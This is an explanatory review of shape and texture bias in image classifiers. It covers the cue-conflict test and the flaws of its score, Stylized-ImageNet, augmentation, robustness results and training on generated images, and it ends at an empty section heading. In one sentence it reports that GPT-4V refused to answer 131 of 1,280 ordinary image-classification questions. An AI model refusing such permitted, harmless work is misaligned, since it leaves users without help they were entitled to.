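# Shape and texture bias in vision models trained on generated images

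## Shape, texture and the cue-conflict test

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, and training adjusts their internal weights until their answers mostly match the labels on a set of example pictures. The standard training set is ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the network arrives at them. A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, and either would usually be enough to find the right label.

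A classifier has a shape bias if it tends to follow shape when shape and texture disagree, and a texture bias if it tends to follow texture. People mostly follow shape, but networks trained on ImageNet photographs often follow texture. A network that relies on texture may mislabel an object with an unusual surface, such as a sofa upholstered in zebra print or a delivery van covered in a picture of fruit, and assign a high probability to the wrong label. Developers now also train classifiers on generated images, but there is little evidence so far on whether this changes which cue a network follows.

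Texture here means the local surface pattern of an object, such as fur, scales or brick, which a viewer can recognise from a small patch. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define it more formally as an image region with the same statistics throughout. By that definition, ordinary objects can form a texture when many are packed together, like bottles on a shelf. Shape means the outline and arrangement of an object's parts, which stay the same when its surface changes. It includes both the silhouette and inner contours, such as the edge of a foreleg against the chest.

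The standard example is a picture with the contours of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made this picture and tested it on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network (one that analyses a picture by sliding small filters across it). The network classified a close-up of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 81.4%, and an ordinary picture of a cat as "tabby cat" with 71.1%. People still see a cat in the combined picture, but the network's top classification was "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, followed by the indri, a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and the black swan at 9.6%.

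This result ran against a common account of convolutional networks, in which early layers detect edges and later layers assemble them into parts and whole objects. There was already reason to doubt that account. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct ImageNet label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of test photographs, against 92.9% for the ordinary network. Patches that small hold almost no outline, so local cues are enough to classify many ImageNet photographs. But this doesn't show whether an unrestricted network, which can also use shape, relies on local cues. Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture, using black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but a network trained only on photographs might fail on a drawing because its training included none. The researchers wanted images that were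 closer to photographs and in which shape and texture conflicted.

### The cue-conflict images

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues made theirs by style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. A trained network processes both source pictures. The method keeps the network's internal responses to the object picture, along with their positions. It reduces the responses to the texture picture to a table of how strongly pairs of features occur together (a Gram matrix), which discards the layout. An optimiser then alters the pixels of a new image step by step until its responses resemble those to the object picture and its table resembles that of the texture picture.

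The source pictures came from 16 everyday classes: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). Each class had ten pictures of objects on a white background and three pictures of textures. The textures were usually patches of skin or fur for animals, and often many objects of the same kind grouped together for manufactured things.

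The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 possible pairs. The researchers generated five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape class and texture class, or 1,280 in total, few enough for one person to view in a single session. They left 80 of these out of the score because the shape and texture classes are the same, as when a bicycle has a bicycle texture, so the cues do not conflict. Papers may therefore give the number of images as 1,280, for the whole set, or 1,200, for the scored images.

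Geirhos and colleagues also kept an object or texture image only if all four of their ImageNet-trained networks classified it correctly, so that a wrong answer on a combined image could not come from a source the networks could not recognize. The filter does not guarantee that a network trained differently, such as one trained without any photographs, would classify the sources correctly.

Ten people took the main test, each viewing all 1,280 images in about 47 minutes. Each trial began with a small square shown for 300 milliseconds to fix the participant's gaze. The image then appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise limits how long the brain can process the image, which makes the comparison fairer with a network that passes each picture through its layers once. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions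 favoured neither shape nor texture, and participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet categories, but the test has only 16 classes. Geirhos and colleagues matched the two using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, so that an answer of "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Many ImageNet categories belong to none of the 16 classes, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the usual scoring ignores them. If a network's best answer is "rabbit" and its next best is "cat", the test records "cat".

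### The score and the answers it leaves out

Each of the 1,200 answers matches the shape class, the texture class or neither. With N_shape and N_texture as the counts of matching answers,

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Texture bias is the remainder, so a shape bias of 25% is a texture bias of 75%. The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. The invented example in the table shows how much this can distort a comparison. It includes two models and the expected result of picking one of the 16 classes at random.

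| | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 240 | 720 | 240 | 25% |
| Model B | 180 | 120 | 900 | 60% |
| Random choice | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 50% |

Model B looks far closer to human vision than model A, yet it recognised fewer shapes, 180 against 240. Its score is high because it is poor at recognising textures, and it failed on three images in four. Random guessing scores 50%, well above an ordinary ImageNet network. A model's score therefore moves towards 50% as its answers approach guesswork, so a strongly texture-biased network will appear more shape-biased as it becomes less accurate.

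Kim and colleagues found that, averaged over a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the models' answers matched the shape on 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 30%, and so matched neither on about half. They also note that a model that answers by shape on 8% of images and by texture on 2% gets the same shape-bias score as one that does so on 80% and 20%. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) likewise warn, in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, that a model can reach a high shape bias by getting a few shapes right and giving nonsense answers on everything else.

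One remedy is to report the shape-bias score alongside the share of images on which the model's answer matched either cue. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, and reports a real case like that of models A and B. InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B had the highest shape bias in the paper's multiple-choice test, 73.8%, and matched one of the cues on 72.25% of images. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3% and matched a cue on 89.33%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all images answered by shape, which was higher for InternVL (about 61%) than for InstructBLIP (about 53%) despite InternVL's lower shape bias.

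Despite this weakness, the score is useful for comparing two models that miss about equally often, because a difference in shape bias then reflects a difference in which cue they favor. For weak models, a shape bias reported without the number of misses is nearly impossible to interpret. Researchers have raised other doubts since 2022, including whether the stylized images show both cues clearly enough to be a fair test.

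### Scores of people and networks

In the original experiment, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue, while the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%. The other three networks also favoured texture, with shape scores of 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports similar figures of 21% for ResNet-50 and an average of 96% for people, with individuals between 92% and 99%. Other scores are usually compared with these values of about 21% and 96%.

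When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore shape and click on the texture, those participants still showed a substantial shape bias, which Gavrikov and colleagues put at roughly 70%. The human preference for shape also appears early in life. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, cite a score of 90% for four-year-olds.

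The 21% shape bias is for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and it can change with the training photographs. Lu and colleagues measured 34% for a ResNet-50 given standard training on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Part of the difference may come from how the scores are calculated, since Lu and colleagues take the median of 16 class scores, while Gavrikov and colleagues pool all the images. A gap of a few points between two papers may therefore mean very little.

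Larger models trained on more pictures generally score between the two reference points. Wolff and colleagues measured a shape bias of 60% for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. ViT-22B, a classifier with 22 billion parameters, reached 87% in the comparison by Jaini and colleagues. Most of the vision-language models in Gavrikov and colleagues' multiple-choice test scored between 53% and 74%. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4V, at 47.9%, which also refused to answer 131 of the 1,280 questions. Refusals, like other misses, do not count toward the score. Changing the question to ask for the shape or for the texture moved the score between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy. These vision-language models date from 2023 and 2024, and the figures may not hold for models on sale in late 2026, which are several generations newer.

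Factors other than size can also produce a high score. Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved during training, imitating the development of human sight from birth to the age of 25. The version tuned for shape scored 94% on a small training set and 90% on ecoset, though the tuning reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. The look of the training pictures can therefore close most of the gap between the two reference scores, even when the architecture stays the same. It is reasonable to expect that generated pictures will also have some effect, whether they raise or lower the score.

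### Training on generated images

To train a classifier on generated images, a researcher writes prompts for each class, such as "a photo of a tabby cat on a sofa", and feeds them to a text-to-image generator. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield thousands. Every picture made from a "tabby cat" prompt is labeled "tabby cat", even if the generator drew something else. The classifier then trains on these labeled pictures just as it would on photographs, and the researcher usually tests it on real photographs. Older work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve as they compete. Other researchers use 3D rendering software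 or programs that draw patterns from mathematical rules. A synthetic-trained model learned only from images made in these ways, and a real-trained model learned from photographs.

A classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training images. Much of an image's texture lies in high-frequency detail, the fine variation between neighbouring pixels, and a generator may get this detail subtly wrong while drawing the outline well. The classifier might then learn a fur texture that real cats do not have, and do badly on real textures. If the generator's textures vary too much to predict the label, the classifier might instead rely on outlines, which is the effect Geirhos and colleagues sought by training on photographs repainted in random styles. Training on generated images does not guarantee either outcome. A model trained this way that does badly on real images will probably also choose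 neither the shape label nor the texture label on many cue-conflict images, in which case its shape bias should be interpreted as cautiously as model B's.

### Confidence and calibration error

A classifier computes a raw number for each class, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. Confidence is the probability of the class that the classifier chooses. For the cat in elephant skin, ResNet-50 chose "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 63.9%. Gavrikov and colleagues found much higher confidence in three vision-language models, which gave nearly all the probability to one answer when the cues conflicted. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases, so the low-ranked alternatives rarely indicated that a second cue was present.

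Confidence is useful to the extent that it matches accuracy. Among all the pictures that a classifier labels with 80% confidence, about 80% of the labels should be right. Calibration error is the average gap between the two. The common version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the test pictures into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the differences in proportion to the number of pictures in each bin:

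ECE = sum over bins of (pictures in bin / all pictures) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures. On 60 of them its confidence is 90% and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 75% and a gap of 15 points. On the other 40 its confidence is 60% and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 65% and a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. This classifier is overconfident on the first group and slightly underconfident on the second, but the ECE doesn't show the difference because it uses only the size of each gap. The ECE also applies only to the kind of picture in the test set. A classifier with a small error on ordinary photographs may still give the wrong label to a sofa in zebra print with 95% confidence, since such sofas are too rare in most test sets to affect the average.

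## Stylized-ImageNet: training on photographs repainted in random styles

The low shape bias of ImageNet-trained networks might come from how convolutional networks work or from the photographs they are trained on. Geirhos and colleagues suspected the photographs. Small patches of an image are often enough to find its ImageNet label, so a network that has learned textures gains little by also learning outlines. To test this, they created Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines of objects but replaced their textures. A ResNet-50 trained on SIN had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs.

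### How AdaIN repaints a photograph

The method used to make the cue-conflict images can take minutes per picture, which is too slow for all of ImageNet. SIN instead uses adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017). AdaIN stylizes a picture in one pass and is nearly a thousand times faster.

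The method first runs the photograph and the painting through the early layers of VGG-19, an existing image classifier. These layers produce a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one visual feature, such as a kind of brushstroke, appears at each position in the picture. For every channel, AdaIN computes the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) over all positions, both for the photograph x and for the painting y. It then replaces the photograph's values with

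AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photograph, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in the painting. A value of 4 at one position in the photograph becomes 16, and a value of 1 at another becomes 7. The first position still has the stronger response, so the layout of the photograph is preserved, while the channel's mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered channels back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained it on about 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings.

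Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN at full strength to repaint each photograph once, drawing the styles from 79,434 paintings. One tabby cat might have the surface of a watercolour and the next thick oil brushwork, but both keep the label "tabby cat". Because the painting is unrelated to the label, texture no longer predicts the label. They made the test images with a different method, so a high score was less likely to reflect familiarity with the quirks of one stylization program.

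To check how much local information remained in SIN, the researchers also trained versions of ResNet-50 that see only small patches of an image. The version limited to 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its five best guesses for only 10.0% of SIN pictures, while the same model trained and tested on ImageNet photographs reached 70.0%. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figures were 48.9% and 86.4%, so larger fragments still contained useful information, perhaps pieces of contour. An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained on SIN reached 79.0%. Its training also carried over to photographs, where it scored 82.6%, while an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored only 16.4% on SIN.

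### Accuracy and the effect of mixing the two sets

The network trained on SIN alone had the 81% shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on SIN and ordinary ImageNet together, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ordinary ImageNet. The table compares the four versions. Accuracy is the share of ordinary ImageNet photographs on which the network's best guess was correct. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects and draws boxes around them in Pascal VOC 2007, a standard test. Corruption error is measured on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs damaged by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, and lower is better.

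| Training images | Accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| SIN | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet, then ImageNet | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on SIN alone lowered accuracy by 16 points. Training on SIN and ImageNet together recovered nearly all of the loss, and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy slightly above that of a network trained only on ImageNet. The researchers started all their SIN training from weights already trained on ImageNet, which gave better results than starting from scratch, so even the SIN-only network had first been trained on real photographs. A model trained only on generated images lacks that earlier training.

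Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gains in robustness to the shift toward shape, since noise and rain disturb an object's texture more than its outline. Their SIN-only network beat the ordinary one on nearly all of a separate set of distortions, including noise and reduced contrast, but it was slightly worse overall on ImageNet-C. There it made fewer errors than the ordinary network on noisy pictures (71.2 against 79.8 for Gaussian noise), but more on zoom blur (90.9 against 79.9) and heavy JPEG compression (89.3 against 76.8). The mixed training set gave the largest improvement. It is therefore unclear whether the gains came from using shape or from training on more varied pictures.

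### A majority of shape decisions without paintings

Models can also be shifted toward shape without repainting their training pictures. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) studied data augmentation, the random changes that developers routinely make to training pictures. The standard recipe cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A crop that small may show a cat's fur but not its overall shape. When they used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

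They then returned to random crops and added milder changes one at a time, each applied to half of the training pictures. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above it. With the 64% minimum crop, every crop covered at least that share of the photograph. The "stronger" version applied the changes to three quarters of the pictures.

| Change added | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
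|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Minimum crop of 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger changes | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network's answer matched either the shape or the texture on about 56% to 62% of test images throughout, so the rising shape-bias score reflects a real change in which cue it used. The number of answers matching shape more than tripled. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. Larger crops caused the biggest single drop in accuracy on photographs, probably because small crops also teach a network to recognise objects that are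 partly out of view.

Architecture mattered much less. A ResNet-50 with its convolutions replaced by attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of a picture against one another, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching convolutional network. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks directly on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, with one or the other as the correct answer. AlexNet and ResNet-50 could learn the shape task. On pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, they learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

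Shape information was present even in networks that rarely used it. A simple classifier given only the internal responses of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet could identify the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Some of the shape information disappeared in the last layers. Training on altered pictures may therefore work partly by giving more weight to features that a network already has.

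### Shape bias and robustness come apart

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated shape from style by training on pictures that had one without the other. They used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 20 ImageNet classes. Some training sets contained edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of contours that a program extracts from photographs. Others contained stylized photographs, stylized edge maps or blends. One network trained only on photographs. Each of the others trained first on its own set, then on that set together with ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged pictures.

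The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on corrupted photographs. The shape-bias column is calculated from the counts with the usual formula.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
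| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but left the network slightly worse on corrupted photographs than one trained normally. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization helps because it adds variety while staying close to natural pictures, and that the stronger shape bias is a by-product. Their comparison of edge maps with stylized photographs depends on counting shape answers, because the usual formula gives stylized photographs the higher shape bias. Other results support the conclusion under either measure. The most robust network was trained on the blended pictures and had a shape bias of only 63%, while two networks with shape biases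 of 94% and 93% differed by six points in robustness. The test used only 100 conflict images, but the researchers report that the pattern also held with 200 classes and deeper networks. Style taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as style taken from paintings.

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations and tested it on 17 sets of altered pictures. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the five sets that change a picture's style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and fell on the 12 sets with noise, blur and similar damage. The first trend is partly circular, because one of the five style sets consists of the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias. Darkening the pictures was the most useful augmentation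 overall and shifting them sideways came third, though neither has an obvious connection with shape.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, including some trained on SIN. Networks with higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with no significant outliers. Neither shape bias nor the other two properties measured could predict how well a network would do across all the tests. The correlation is evidence against treating a high shape-bias score as a general sign of quality, though it doesn't prove that shape bias lowers accuracy.

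### Which cue a network learns

If robustness has other causes, it is still unclear why these changes to the training pictures affect shape bias. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial tasks that control how often texture matches the label. In the simplest, each picture combined one of four shapes with one of four textures, and the shape was the correct answer. A small convolutional network trained normally, with textures that usually matched the label, classified 89.4% of test pictures correctly when textures matched labels at the same rate. When shape and texture conflicted, its accuracy was 5.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose the texture's label 87.9% of the time. The same network trained first on random textures reached 81.2% on the conflicting pictures, with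 almost no loss on the matched ones (87.7%). A small vision transformer, a network that compares patches of a picture with one another, also relied on texture after normal training, with 3.8% accuracy on the conflicting pictures.

In a second experiment, they laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Here p is the share of training pictures whose texture belongs to their own class, and K is the number of classes. The information that the texture gives about the label, in bits, is

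I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p) / (K − 1))

With ten classes, this is zero when p is 0.10, because a texture then matches the label no more often than chance. It rises to about 1.7 bits at p = 0.75 and 3.3 bits at p = 1. The researchers trained simple classifiers on fixed image features, most of them from existing networks. Accuracy on conflict pictures fell from 56.9% at p = 0.10 to 44.9% at p = 0.75, then dropped to 11.4% at p = 1. The classifiers mostly stopped relying on the object only when the training data had no exceptions. Networks trained from scratch were more easily misled by texture. At p = 0.75 they already gave the texture's label on 74.7% of conflict pictures, against 6.8% at p = 0.10.

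The early protection faded quickly with further training. After one more pass through CIFAR-10 pictures in which the texture strongly predicted the label, the networks that began at p = 0.10 classified by texture 82.7% of the time, and after 48 passes they always did. The fine-tuned network of Geirhos and colleagues may also have lost some of its shape bias, since its last stage of training used ordinary photographs. Its good accuracy does not show that it kept a shape bias near 81%.

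Networks trained on photographs can also learn to favour shape without any random textures, if the presentation of the photographs changes during training. Lu and colleagues' "developmental visual diet" imitates the development of human sight by improving sharpness, contrast and colour as training proceeds. Its contrast step removes the faint components of a picture's pattern of light and dark, and removes fewer of them over time. Besides the version that scored 90% on ecoset, two milder versions raised ResNet-50's shape bias there from 34% to 70% and 83%. The mildest version was also slightly more accurate than normal training (65.0% against 63.0%), while the 83% version lost 4.3 points of accuracy.

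Most of the effect came from the contrast change, which alone gave a shape bias of 73%. Blur alone gave 41%, barely above the baseline. Lu and colleagues explain that strong components mostly carry an object's overall structure, while faint ones carry texture. Park and colleagues found that degrading pictures did not help if their texture still predicted the label. Lower image quality seems to encourage the use of shape mainly when it removes the texture cue.

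When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of the diet, the network gave fewer shape answers than with the natural order, especially in the middle and later parts of training. With the natural order, a strong shape bias appeared early and stayed as the pictures sharpened. This differs from the rapid loss that Park and colleagues saw, possibly because their artificial textures were a far easier and more reliable clue than the fur and scales in ecoset photographs.

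Lu and colleagues also tested whether a high score on conflict images means that a network uses whole shapes. They used IllusionBench, in which the contents of each scene are arranged to form an abstract shape. The network trained on the strictest version of the diet recognised the shape in 36.2% of these pictures, compared with 14.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures and 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on stylized pictures may therefore teach a network to ignore texture without teaching it much about overall arrangement.

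These experiments support the idea that a network adopts the cue that predicts the labels best and earliest in training. SIN makes texture useless as a predictor, and colour distortion and noise make it less reliable. Small random crops have the opposite effect because they damage the outline but leave the texture. The developmental diet delays texture until the network has learned to use shape. Hermann and colleagues saw a trace of this timing in networks trained on ordinary photographs, where the share of texture-based answers peaked very early in training and then declined.

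How much a network relies on a cue depends on how easily it can extract the cue, as well as on how well the cue predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours each partly predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too much, even if the square was the better predictor. They suggest that textures and backgrounds have a similar advantage in photographs because they cover many pixels. Texture doesn't always have this advantage, though. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), AlexNet was trained on artificial pictures in which shape and texture predicted the label equally well, and its internal responses came to represent shape more clearly than texture. Shape was also easier to decode from the network before training.

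For generated training images, this mechanism makes the link between texture and label matter more than realism. Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) images look nothing like photographs, yet models trained on them learned features that worked on photographs. A generator that draws striped fur on nearly every tabby cat therefore encourages a classifier to learn the fur much as photographs do.

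## Re-tests of the cue-conflict score, 2022 to 2026

Training on repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% on a fixed set of test images. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, produced a change of similar size in an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by editing the cue-conflict images instead. The model's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 87.7% with its weights unchanged.

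### The background and the size of the object

Style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture. In the picture of the cat with elephant skin, the skin continues past the cat's outline to the edges of the frame, so texture takes up far more pixels than shape.

In an earlier experiment, Wolff and Wolff trained ResNet-18 networks on artificial pictures that each contained two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, then tested them on pictures whose two features belonged to different classes. The networks tended to classify pictures by the feature that covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. When the researchers swapped the features' sizes, the networks' preferences reversed.

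The table shows the results of editing the images of Geirhos and colleagues. The last two columns give each bias multiplied by the share of images that the network classified by either shape or texture.

| Test images | Shape bias | Classified by either cue | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% | 52% |
| Object on a landscape | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32% | 26% |
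| Texture outside the object masked | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| Masked, complete objects only | 72.8% | 66.5% | 48% | 18% |
| Masked, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% | 7% |
| Masked, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% | 5% |

Masking the background tripled the score, while the share of images classified by either shape or texture hardly changed. The score therefore rose because about 30 in every 100 images switched from being classified by texture to being classified by shape, not because of extra guessing.

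Shrinking the object raises the score because an object at half size keeps half the length of its outline but only a quarter of its area, and the area carries the texture. At quarter size, the network recognised fewer shapes than at half size, but the score still rose slightly because texture answers fell even faster.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, reached a similar result with a test from child psychology. A psychologist shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it an invented name such as "dax", and asks which other objects are also daxes, including one with the same shape and one with the same surface. To test networks, they used triplets of pictures, each with an anchor, a shape match and a texture match. They compared the network's internal responses to the three pictures just before its final classification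 layer, and counted the match closer to the anchor as the network's choice. Every triplet yields a choice, so the score includes all of them.

The researchers built the triplets from the cue-conflict images and faded the background texture to white over six levels. With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of triplets. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. A vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, chose shape in 70% to 80% of triplets. Every model chose shape more often as the background faded.

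The exact scores should be treated with caution, because a ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a fairly strong shape bias. The anchor and its shape match came from the same source picture, so their outlines lined up exactly. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, all the models still chose shape more often than texture. With invented shapes and textures, the scores were lower, and some models preferred texture when the objects were large. The effect of the background is well supported, but the level of the score depends on many details of the pictures.

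Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the background masking with 86 models in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* and found that the cue-conflict score rose substantially across the models. For ordinary networks, masking raised the score about as much as training on stylized images raised it on the original images.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

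Even a well-balanced cue-conflict test only measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, and the network may still depend on the other cue when it classifies ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, 2025) therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy each network lost.

They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up the overall layout. A 6 × 6 grid gives tiles about 37 pixels wide, which also breaks up the parts. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which blurs fine variation but mostly spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

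The test set had 50 photographs for each of the 16 classes, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people saw each photograph in one randomly chosen version, with the same exposure time and visual noise as in the original experiment. They chose from an alphabetical list of class names or clicked "not clear". Geirhos and colleagues had used icons instead of names. The networks classified the same pictures. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

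| | Large tiles shuffled | Small tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

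Shuffling small image tiles reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly three quarters, although each tile kept its fur or scales intact. A network that relied only on texture should have lost little accuracy. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy by only a fifth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

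"Local shape" here means parts of an object rather than its whole outline. The basic ResNet-50 performed fairly well with 75-pixel tiles and badly with 37-pixel ones, so it seems to need structures between those sizes, perhaps an ear or a wheel.

In 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, shuffling small tiles hurt a ResNet-50's performance more than smoothing texture did. The model relied unusually little on local shape for categories such as zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, and unusually heavily on texture for alligators and stingrays.

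Burgert and colleagues measured the alterations on 800 photographs and found that, by their measure, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling small tiles left only 18% of the shape. Part of the gap between the 20% loss from altering texture and the 72% loss from altering shape may therefore arise because texture was altered less severely.

Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the tiles meet. To test the effect of these edges, the researchers copied the tile borders onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the borders alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54.0% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 6.9%. Shuffling clearly does damage of its own, but the borders can account for around half of the loss. The experiment is good evidence that these networks need more than surface patches, but weaker evidence about how much they need texture.

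The cues a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it was trained on. According to *Rethinking how models "see"*, published by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where the team works, the project began as an attempt to compare models trained on everyday photographs with models trained on satellite images. The networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

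### Leaking cues and the REFINED-BIAS test

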